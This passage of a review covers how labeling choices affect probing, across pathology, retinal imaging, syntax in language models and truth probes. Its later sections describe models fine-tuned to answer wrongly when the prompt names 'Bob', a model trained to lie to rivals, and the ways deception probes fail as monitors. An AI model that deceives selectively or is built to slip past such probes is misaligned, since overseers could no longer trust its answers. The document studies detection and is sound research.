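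Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared the machine's feature with the human definition. Of 175 published patches with the machine's feature, 117 (67%) also met the human definition. None of the 125 patches without the feature did. In the mismatched patches, a thin band of tissue often separated the cancer from the fat. In others, inflamed tissue or clusters of nerve cells merely resembled cancer.

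The human definition may also be the better one. About a third of the 138 tumors without direct contact still had the machine's feature, but patients with these tumors didn't have significantly worse outcomes than the rest. There were only about 45 such patients, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. If direct contact is what matters, a probe trained on the machine's clusters would learn too broad a concept, like the "damaged" leaf category that combined insect holes with fungus.

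Later evidence supports the link with survival. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled seven groups with 5,932 patients and found that those whose tumors directly touched fat cells died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (1.55 to 2.01). All the studies looked back at old cases, and two of the four researchers had helped develop the concept. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) found that this contact was more common in tumors that networks rated as high-risk, based on more than 4,000 patients from four international groups.

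So specialists lacked a name for this pattern until about 2021, but people were able to find it without a network.

### Men's and women's eyes

Eye doctors had no known way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can do it very well, and one trained on about 1.8 million photographs reached an AUC of 0.97. The labels came from patient records, so they could be accurate even though no expert could have supplied them from the photographs.

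Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), looked for the difference between male and female retinas. They trained a much weaker network on about 3,300 photographs, and it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They then studied heat maps of the regions it relied on, and photographs altered to shift its prediction toward male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

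The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses that a computer could measure, such as "men's vessels have more branches". This step depended on what they happened to notice. They admit that it was subjective and that they proposed no general difference in the macula, the central area that earlier studies had pointed to.

They tested the hypotheses on 100 new photographs and retested nine of them on another 400. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

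| Expected difference in men | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel area in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
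| More vessel area overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the center | 0.55 | 0.02 (reversed) | No |
| More vessel area in the lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 (reversed) | No |

All the differences shrank in the second test, which is common when researchers select the largest effects from a small sample. Without the retest, the researchers in this study would have reported four differences that weren't confirmed and greatly overstated most of the others.

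Even the five confirmed differences are less certain than they seem. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because each hypothesis predicted a direction, but with two-sided tests the results for total length and the upper outer quarter would miss the usual significance threshold. The other three would pass, but two of them, branches and branching points, measure almost the same thing.

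Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Everyone saw pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Training took about 15 minutes and included a short presentation, then 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| Group | Correct before training | Correct after training |
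|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and improved equally, so years of examining retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an older study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to take long experience. Novices did as well as professionals once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to them. In both cases, finding the feature was apparently harder than applying it.

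The AUC is also the chance of picking correctly from such a pair, so people ended up about as good as the network that inspired the hypotheses. It isn't clear that they did so by using the five differences. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone relying on a difference of 0.30 standard deviations would pick the man's eye in only 58% of pairs. Using all five differences would raise that to about 65% if they were unrelated, and presumably to less because most of them concern the same vessels. People may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs. As in the study with chess grandmasters, there was no control group. A control group here could have practiced with feedback but without the presentation.

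### What trained search leaves unseen

The pattern of cancer next to fat was already visible on slides. An experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) suggests how experts can overlook something visible. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how 24 experienced radiologists searched five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

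Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Expertise did not necessarily cause it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) reports that expertise can increase such blindness, but notes that none of the novices in Drew and colleagues' experiment saw the gorilla, while four radiologists did. A gorilla is irrelevant to a diagnosis, so missing it might be harmless. Other experiments have used findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024).

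All the radiologists had a word for gorillas, so a missing category doesn't explain why the gorilla went unmentioned. They would surely have found it if someone had asked, "Is there a gorilla?" The tumor feature may be a similar case, since pathologists could recognize it once they knew what to look for. The retina is different because ophthalmologists could only guess when researchers asked them directly which eye was the man's.

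One possible remedy is software that flags anything unusual in an image without being told what to look for. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026), Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues reviewed such methods for retinal images. They found that the methods can identify established signs of disease without labels, but more readily detect those with strong contrast and clear structure. Subtle abnormalities, which specialists are presumably also most likely to have missed, remain difficult to detect.

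### Artifacts of equipment or patient mix

A feature that no specialist recognizes may come from how the image was made rather than from the body. If one hospital treats sicker patients and uses a different scanner, a network can predict outcomes by detecting which scanner was used. Labels taken from patient records do not prevent this, because nobody has confirmed that the relevant sign is in the tissue.

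The knee researchers checked for this in several ways. The coefficient linking the network's score to pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77 when they controlled for the clinic, the patient's age, weight, smoking and several other factors. Controlling for race, income and education instead lowered it to 0.83, so the network hadn't simply learned to recognize who was Black or poor. They also trained on four of the five clinics and tested on the fifth, leaving out each clinic in turn. On average, the score then accounted for 31% of the racial gap, down from the original 43% but still much more than the 7% for the grade. All five clinics belonged to one study, however, and the researchers called for tests in other populations.

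Wulczyn and colleagues found that one of their top ten clusters was an artifact, consisting partly of out-of-focus tissue. The network gave this cluster low risk scores, though the link was clear only in patients from 1984 to 2007, not in those from 2008 to 2013. The evidence for the tumor adipose feature is stronger. The pathologists in Monza found it with microscopes, on slides from another country, so it can't be a scanner artifact. It also predicted survival among tumors of the same depth category, so it isn't just a sign of how deeply the tumor has grown.

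Delavari and colleagues excluded diseased eyes and made sure that the men and women in their two hypothesis tests were similar in age. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. But all 500 photographs in these tests came from one hospital in Vancouver, with no information on ethnicity, so the five differences still need testing elsewhere.

Networks' ability to tell sex from the retina has held up better, though their accuracy varies with the patients. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), accuracy fell from 86.5% on photographs from the original source to 78.6% at an outside clinic, where it was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the center of the retina. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) still identified sex from retinas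 damaged by diabetes, and suggests that the disease may add further differences between the sexes.

The largest recent test comes from Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), whose paper *The German National Cohort* describes eye examinations of 48,460 adults at 18 centers. Networks trained on photographs from these examinations identified sex with 84% accuracy. All the centers used the same camera model, so differences between camera models can't explain the result. The accuracy figure doesn't show which features the networks use, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes them as elusive even after heat maps and quantitative analysis.

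## Language models probed with linguists' categories

Linguists have several complete vocabularies for the grammar of a sentence, whereas specialists had no word for what a network had found in some medical images. Each vocabulary has its own manual for annotators, and the manuals conflict. Anyone who trains a probe to detect grammar therefore has to choose a set of categories first. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on grammar in language models, analyzed 147 studies that used probes.

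### One sentence, two trees

Many probes for grammar look for a dependency tree, in which every word attaches to another word, called its head, except for one word at the top. A scheme called Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words such as nouns and verbs directly to each other. Its variant, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), puts function words such as "has" and "from" higher in the tree. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", four words get different heads:

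| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| has | chased | none (top of the tree) |
| chased | none (top of the tree) | has |
| from | room | chased |
| room | chased | from |

Both trees are valid. Finnish expresses "from" with an ending on the noun, so UD treats the English word as just a marker on "room" to keep the trees of different languages similar. SUD is meant to bring out such differences between languages. Its trees are also taller. The longest path down the SUD tree here has four steps (has, chased, from, room, the), compared with two in UD.

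In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020), Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues tested which scheme fits the activations of two early language models, BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages. They used a structural probe, which learns a matrix B such that

‖B(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the tree,

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the activations for the two words. "Chased" and "room" should end up at a distance of 1 if the probe learns from UD trees, and 2 if it learns from SUD trees. A second probe estimates how far each word is from the top, and the two together yield a complete tree. The score is the percentage of words with the correct head.

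Averaged over the languages, the probes of BERT scored up to four points higher with UD than with SUD. The probes of ELMo also scored higher with UD, but their scores were lower than BERT's (65% at best, while BERT exceeded 79% in some languages). However, the results varied a great deal between languages.

| Language | Share of words like "from" | Average tree height, UD | Average tree height, SUD | Better fit |
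|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 4.4 | 8.2 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Italian | 14% | 4.2 | 6.3 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.4 | 4.2 | No clear difference |
| Korean | 2% | 3.9 | 4.1 | No clear difference |
| Turkish | 3% | 3.0 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Basque | 2% | 3.5 | 4.2 | SUD |

UD's advantage was largest in the languages where SUD trees are much taller than UD trees, with a correlation of 0.82.

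Differences in annotators' skill can't explain these results. Kulmizev and colleagues used SUD trees converted from the UD trees, so both sets of labels rest on the same annotators' judgments of the same sentences and differ only in the annotation scheme. A researcher who probed Japanese with SUD alone would have concluded that BERT represents Japanese grammar rather poorly, and more careful annotation would not have corrected that conclusion.

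SUD's designers describe the two schemes as nearly isomorphic, which means that fixed rules can turn one kind of tree into the other with little loss. Converting the UD probe's output might well give better SUD trees than the SUD probe produces, so the gap between the probes doesn't show that the models contain UD's analysis and lack SUD's. Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers, which adjust BERT itself. These attached 89.9% of words correctly with UD and 89.6% with SUD, so SUD trees aren't generally harder to learn. The gap between the probes seems to depend on which trees a distance-based probe can recover.

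Later work on larger models supports this reading. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on UD trees with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and a large version of BERT. The probes were far more accurate than a comparison of the raw activations, but this advantage shrank deeper in the tree and was gone ten levels down. A scheme with taller trees therefore starts at a disadvantage. The probes also tended to link words that are close together in the sentence. When adverbs put three words between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points.

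Annotators who follow the same manual can still label the same construction differently. *AfriSUD* (2026) is a collection of SUD trees for African languages, several of which string verbs together in one clause. The teams working on different languages chose different labels for this construction, so the published statistics had to combine them.

### A distinction that UD can't express

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for a grammatical distinction that UD distances ignore. They trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Then they applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

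- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three UD trees, "him" or "he" is one step from "eat" or "ate", so a probe that had learned only UD distances should put the two words about equally far apart each time. In most layers of all 13 models, the probe's distance was longer in the second question and shorter in the third than in the first. The differences were modest, roughly 5% to 20% of the distance in the first question.

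Phase theory, a rival theory from Noam Chomsky's work, does distinguish these clauses. In this theory, grammar builds sentences in units called phases, and the three questions contain different numbers of them. Chen and Chin propose that words in the same phase lie closer together in the activations, which would account for both differences.

Two ordinary causes together could produce the same pattern. In the second question, "to" separates the two words, and structural probes tend to place separated words further apart. In the third, "he ate" is a typical subject and verb, a pair the probe must have seen linked many times in training. To try to rule out such causes, Chen and Chin left the embedded clause alone and swapped only the main verb's activations, for example those of "think" for those of "expect". According to phase theory, this should change the distance between "he" and "ate"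 in one direction and the distance between "what" and "he" in the other. The distances changed as predicted in 8 of the 13 models, which is decent but not conclusive support.

Whichever explanation is right, no one would have noticed the difference from a high score on UD trees. Chen and Chin chose these questions because they knew a second theory.

### Probes that can learn random labels

A high score says little about a vocabulary if the probe could have learned almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger for parts of speech, using a standard set of 45 tags. They drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and applied it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. Such tags contain no grammar, and a probe can get them right only by memorizing which word has which tag.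 Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

The table shows results for one layer of ELMo, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large neural network is nearly as accurate on nonsense ones. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes words easier to identify.

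*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the method because random tags make an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same random tag, so the control rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe got 74% of the random tags right, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for learning random tags, since the activations already identify the word, which is most of what the control task requires.

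Researchers still use control tasks on newer models, and some design them to test for a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting their position. One control therefore used random labels that depended only on position, and another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

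High selectivity, meaning that a probe learns the real labels much better than random ones, shows that the labels match something in the activations, but it doesn't rule out that another set of categories would match better. UD and SUD trees could both be much easier to learn than random trees, and so could the labels of an annotator who consistently mixes up two tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability, states that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is too strong a conclusion when several vocabularies compete.

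### Categories that come from the activations

Another approach is to give the probe less to copy. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, told their probe only whether a phrase was a named entity (a person, place, date and so on), without saying which kind. The probe had to answer through 32 unnamed subclasses:

p = S / (1 + S), where S = exp(w₁·z) + exp(w₂·z) + … + exp(w₃₂·z).

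The probability p is high if the phrase scores high on any one subclass. Two extra terms in the training objective pushed the probe to use many subclasses overall but only one for each phrase. The researchers then compared the subclasses with the standard categories. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Standard category | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
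| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Organization | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A category that emerges without labels, like ELMo's "person", is much better evidence than a high score from a probe trained on that category. The low scores are harder to interpret because the method can overlook structure, as Michael and colleagues warn. With BERT, a probe trained on the standard categories scored 0.87 overall, against 0.48 for the subclasses, so the activations contain distinctions that the subclasses missed.

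Some subclasses cross the boundaries of the standard categories. Those categories separate "three" from "third", but in both BERT and ELMo the subclasses grouped small numbers with words like "third" and kept larger numbers apart, with the boundary at about seven. For semantic roles (who did what to whom), the standard labels amount to about 9 evenly used categories, while the probes found the equivalent of 19 in BERT and 22 in ELMo. An ordinary probe for the standard roles would have merged these finer groups without losing accuracy. People still chose the yes/no question, and a different question would have produced different subclasses.

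Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, also worked without a preset question. They sorted BERT's final-layer activations for about 210,000 word occurrences in news articles into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators then looked at 279 of the clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful. Their agreement on this had a kappa of 0.61. On whether two neighboring clusters formed a meaningful larger group, kappa was 0.64. Both figures measure agreement on yes/no judgments, not on the names they gave the clusters. The annotators also added each new name to a shared list for later rounds, which would have made their wording more uniform.

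The annotators ended up with 174 names, of which 152 concern meaning and only one concerns syntax. Many are narrower than anything in a linguist's tag set. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages and its neighbor contained decimal numbers used for money, while the standard tag for both is "cardinal number". Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "granny". Some names, such as one for a group of soccer players, required knowledge of the world. An annotator who didn't follow soccer might have named that group "surnames", and the study didn't test how much such differences in knowledge affect the results.

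Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing schemes, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Part-of-speech tags matched 30% of the clusters, and 50% after the researchers merged the tags into nine broad classes. Capitalization matched 23%, and semantic tags matched 10%. The other schemes, including one based on phrases and one based on a psychological word list, each matched at most 9%. A cluster can match several schemes, so these percentages can't be added to find how many clusters matched none.

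The low figures don't mean that BERT lacks grammar. The researchers had removed function words such as "from", on which UD and SUD disagree most. Clusters of single words also can't show how words relate in a sentence. The result also depends on what the model was trained to do. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports that 87% of final-layer clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, apparently in a version of BERT trained further to predict those tags.

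Dalvi and colleagues say that BERT may have learned a relation that people can't comprehend in the 36 clusters in which annotators found no meaning. Other annotators might have found a meaning, as with the unexplained chess features. A later tool from the same line of work, *ConceptX* (2022), automatically suggests labels to annotators based on parts of speech and other existing categories. This saves effort but may also steer annotators back to the vocabulary that the clusters were supposed to avoid.

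### Flipped labels and a disputed grammar test

Sparse autoencoders also find groupings without labels, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes trained on their features are more resistant to wrong labels. This is plausible because an ordinary probe can use thousands of activations to fit the errors, as Wang and Zhang found for images, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to fit them. For each of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, in steps of five percentage points, and scored the probes on unaltered test labels. They compared logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with logistic regression on 128 autoencoder features, and repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B.

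On average, the features gave no meaningful advantage at any noise level. They also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. With plenty of clean data, the feature probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets.

Menon and colleagues' result implies that, with enough data, random label flips don't change the direction of the simplest concept vector at any noise level below 50%. This limits how much other methods can improve on it. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so no method can help. As with the random noise in bird labels, the experiment doesn't show the effect of systematic mistakes.

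The features' share of wins depended heavily on the baseline. It rose to 19.6% when the feature probes could use every word of a text and the ordinary probes only the last one, but dropped to 8.7% when both could use the whole text. Two of the researchers had reported in an earlier online post about the project that autoencoders were useful for probing, and they later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

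Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports the opposite for one practical task. In its *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, probes on autoencoder features were better than other methods at finding personal information in text when labels were noisy. The two results are compatible, since Kantamneni and colleagues also found individual datasets where probes on these features did better. But a single task chosen by a company with an interest in the outcome is weaker evidence than an average over 113 datasets.

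Kantamneni and colleagues also found apparent labeling errors in one of their datasets, CoLA, which contains sentences from linguistics publications labeled as grammatical or not. An autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was active on sentences labeled grammatical, such as "He will can go". An ordinary probe picked out similar cases, including "Susan hopes herself to sleep". They then had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) vote on 1,000 of the sentences. The majority disagreed with 25% of the labels, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native English speakers.

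At least some of these "errors" are correct English. The list of suspicious sentences includes "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is well formed. The language models' vote rejected it too. The linguists were right about this sentence, and the supposedly clean labels were wrong because the construction is rare.

The vote is also a doubtful way to rank the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues report that on sentences where the vote and the original label differ, the single feature beat a probe on 128 features, which beat the ordinary probe. But on those sentences, agreeing with the vote means disagreeing with the original label. A probe that reproduced the linguists' labels perfectly would score 0%, and a coin toss would score 50%, so a method can do well there just by having learned the original labels badly. Over all the sentences, the three methods were about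 equally accurate when scored against the vote. Someone who knows the rarer constructions of English would have to check the 250 or so disputed labels to find out how many are wrong.

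## Language models probed for truth and abusive language

Labels for whether a statement is true can be harder to check than labels for whether a sentence is grammatical. A linguist can settle most disputes about grammar, but labelers who share a misconception all make the same mistake. Good labels are hardest to get for questions that people can't answer, and one reason researchers want truth probes is to find out whether a language model encodes the answers to those questions.

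### The truth or what the labelers believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. If a thief tampers with the camera, the video may look fine even though the diamond is gone. But the AI can predict that video correctly only if it takes the tampering into account, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its activations. Its owners therefore train a "reporter", an extra output of the network, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people know the answer and hope that it will also be right when people would be fooled.

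Two very different reporters could pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the network has computed into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers wherever people are right. If people make even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

Preferring the simpler reporter could select the human simulator, which is the wrong one. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the network tracks individual cells on a grid, while people see only larger objects made of cells. The direct translator needs a dictionary that gives the exact pattern of cells for every object, while the human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. As the patterns get larger, the dictionary grows faster than the rules do.

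A linear probe is much less flexible than a reporter, but its labels can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose labelers judge 1,000 statements about which city is the capital of a region, half of them true. They believe the largest city is always the capital, so they reject 50 true statements and accept 50 false ones. One probe has learned which statements are true, and another which statements the labelers accept.

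| Statements and answer key | Accuracy of the truth probe | Accuracy of the belief probe |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, scored against the labels | 90% | 100% |
| All 1,000, scored against the truth | 100% | 90% |
| The 100 misjudged, scored against the labels | 0% | 100% |
| The 100 misjudged, scored against the truth | 100% | 0% |

If both probes answer only yes or no, their AUCs against the labels are also 0.90 and 1. A researcher who has only the labels will choose the belief probe. If the 100 errors were random instead, the truth probe would still score best. If the labelers skip the 100 statements because they feel unsure, both probes score 100% and the researcher can't use the labels to choose between them.

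A linear probe can compute little on its own, so it can learn the labelers' belief only if the activations already contain the necessary information. In this example, the network would need to represent which city is the largest, and a large language model probably does. Common misconceptions are probably also easy to find in the activations, because language models learn to predict what people write.

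### Probing models that give wrong answers on purpose

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes keep tracking the truth when a model's answers don't. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The errors followed rules that resemble human mistakes. For example, one rule labels a city the capital if it has the largest population in its region, and another labels a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

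In the first main test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. In a harder version, they trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured success as

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, scored against the truth. In the harder test, the average floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. Without the change in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

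The best method runs each question once with each of its two possible answers and gives the probe both sets of activations. The researchers also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels. It looks for a direction that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

| Probe in the harder test | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on both answers | 75% |
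| Difference between averages, question only | 69% |
| Logistic regression, question only | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search, easy questions only | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, all questions | 15% |

A method that hardly needs labels can use every question, including those too hard for people. Surprisingly, using every question made it much worse, as the last two rows show.

The probes also failed in other conditions. In late layers, they often tracked the model's answer instead of the truth, so the researchers chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. On science exam questions, the best method recovered only 40%. On capitals and book authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the percentage recovered means little. When the questions were worded in many styles, contrast-consistent search on one model fell from recovering 67% to recovering nothing,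 while logistic regression on both answers fell only from 87% to 83%.

These results are encouraging, but all the probes in the harder test learned from correct labels. It is therefore a good test for a labeler who knows which questions are easy and answers only those, but not for one who is confidently wrong. Another experiment came closer to testing that case by training probes on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts and applying them to Alice's prompts. The model answered Alice's prompts correctly, but the probes' predictions did not track those answers. The probes had apparently learned Bob's rule, much as Christiano and colleagues feared a reporter would learn people's mistakes.

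### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Most projects can afford some expert labels but not enough. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between good and cheap labels. Good labels were the correct answers and cost $1 each in an invented currency. Cheap labels cost $0.10 each and came from a small language model that was often wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The table shows the best average accuracy on three sets of yes/no questions.

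| Budget | Best accuracy | Best share of cheap labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Cheap labels are the better buy on a very small budget, because a few dozen good ones are too few to learn from. A mixture works best on a medium budget. At $257, it would contain roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, with about half the money going to each kind. Cheap labels aren't worth buying at all on a large budget.

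On a $257 budget, using the good labels for the examples where the model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Park and colleagues gained far more from targeted corrections in their bird experiments, but they corrected concepts in the same photographs they were testing. Larger models needed fewer good labels. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on a broad set of exam questions with just ten examples.

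The dollar thresholds won't carry over directly to probes, because Mallen and Belrose changed the network's weights instead of fitting a classifier to frozen activations. Their cheap labels also came from a weak model, not from people. A larger model may have trouble predicting the weak model's mistakes, but a popular misconception could be easy to predict. If so, more cheap labels would only reinforce the misconception, and a researcher would need expert labels for the statements it affects.

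### Labels that fit two properties

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed how completely a probe can fail when its labels fit two properties. In a simple game, a language model receives a secret value, 0 or 1. It should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials could learn either. On rival trials they are always opposites, so for any such probe

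AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained the model Gemma 2 9B to play the game, and it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials in the final layer, which means it ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial, with the true value as the label, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the truth, though a researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide it.

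The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't test how much of the improvement came from that. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a leftover copy of it. In another version, the models had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which suggests it wasn't just reading a copy. However, the models in that version lied on only some of the rival trials.

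A probe doesn't always fail when two properties agree on its training data. Some models in the study gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, and probes trained only on their ally trials still had truth AUCs of 0.82 and 0.97 on rival trials. But accuracy on ally trials doesn't show whether a probe will still detect truth on rival trials. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were 100% accurate on ally trials but had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials.

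The remedy requires correct labels for cases where the two properties differ. Jayabahu notes that someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may have no such labels. A labeler with a misconception has a similar problem. In the capitals example, the useful cases are the 100 misjudged statements, and the labeler mislabels all of them.

Probes for deception can have a related labeling problem. Researchers often train them on responses to honest and deceptive instructions, and label each response by its instruction. If the two instructions are equally common, the share of labels that correctly describe whether the model lied is

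½ × [(1 − share of lies under honest instructions) + share of lies under deceptive instructions].

If answers are labeled as honest or deceptive according to the instruction, and a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, only 77.5% of the labels are right. Most of the wrong labels mark truthful answers as lies because the model was told to deceive but didn't. Jayabahu tested probes trained on such labels on the secret-value game, using only trials with the deceptive instruction. In the two tests with enough examples, the probes' AUCs for telling lies from truthful answers were 0.607 and 0.080, so they couldn't reliably detect lying.

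In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide some evidence that a language model represents what people believe separately from what is true. They compared falsehoods that people once believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. In Llama 3.3 70B, the vector separating these two groups had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth vector, so the two directions were unrelated. When the model played a historical character such as Darwin, the truth probe still gave the two groups similar scores, although the character's beliefs scored a little higher.

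This suggests that a good truth probe doesn't just measure what people used to think. But the comparison made a low similarity likely, because every statement used to find the belief vector was false, so truth could not help separate the groups. The labels for historical beliefs also came from a language model, not from historians. And the truth probe was trained on correctly labeled statements, so the study doesn't show what a probe would learn from a Victorian's labels. If the two directions are separate, a probe could find either one, depending on its labels.

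*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the assumption that correct labels show what a model knows. A labeler can check on a map that Bissau is not in Congo, but the label doesn't show whether the model knows it. A model may also have learned nothing about something missing from its training data, but a probe with only two answers must still classify the statement as true or false. A low score on correct labels may therefore mean that the model lacks knowledge the labeler has.

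### Slang and abuse

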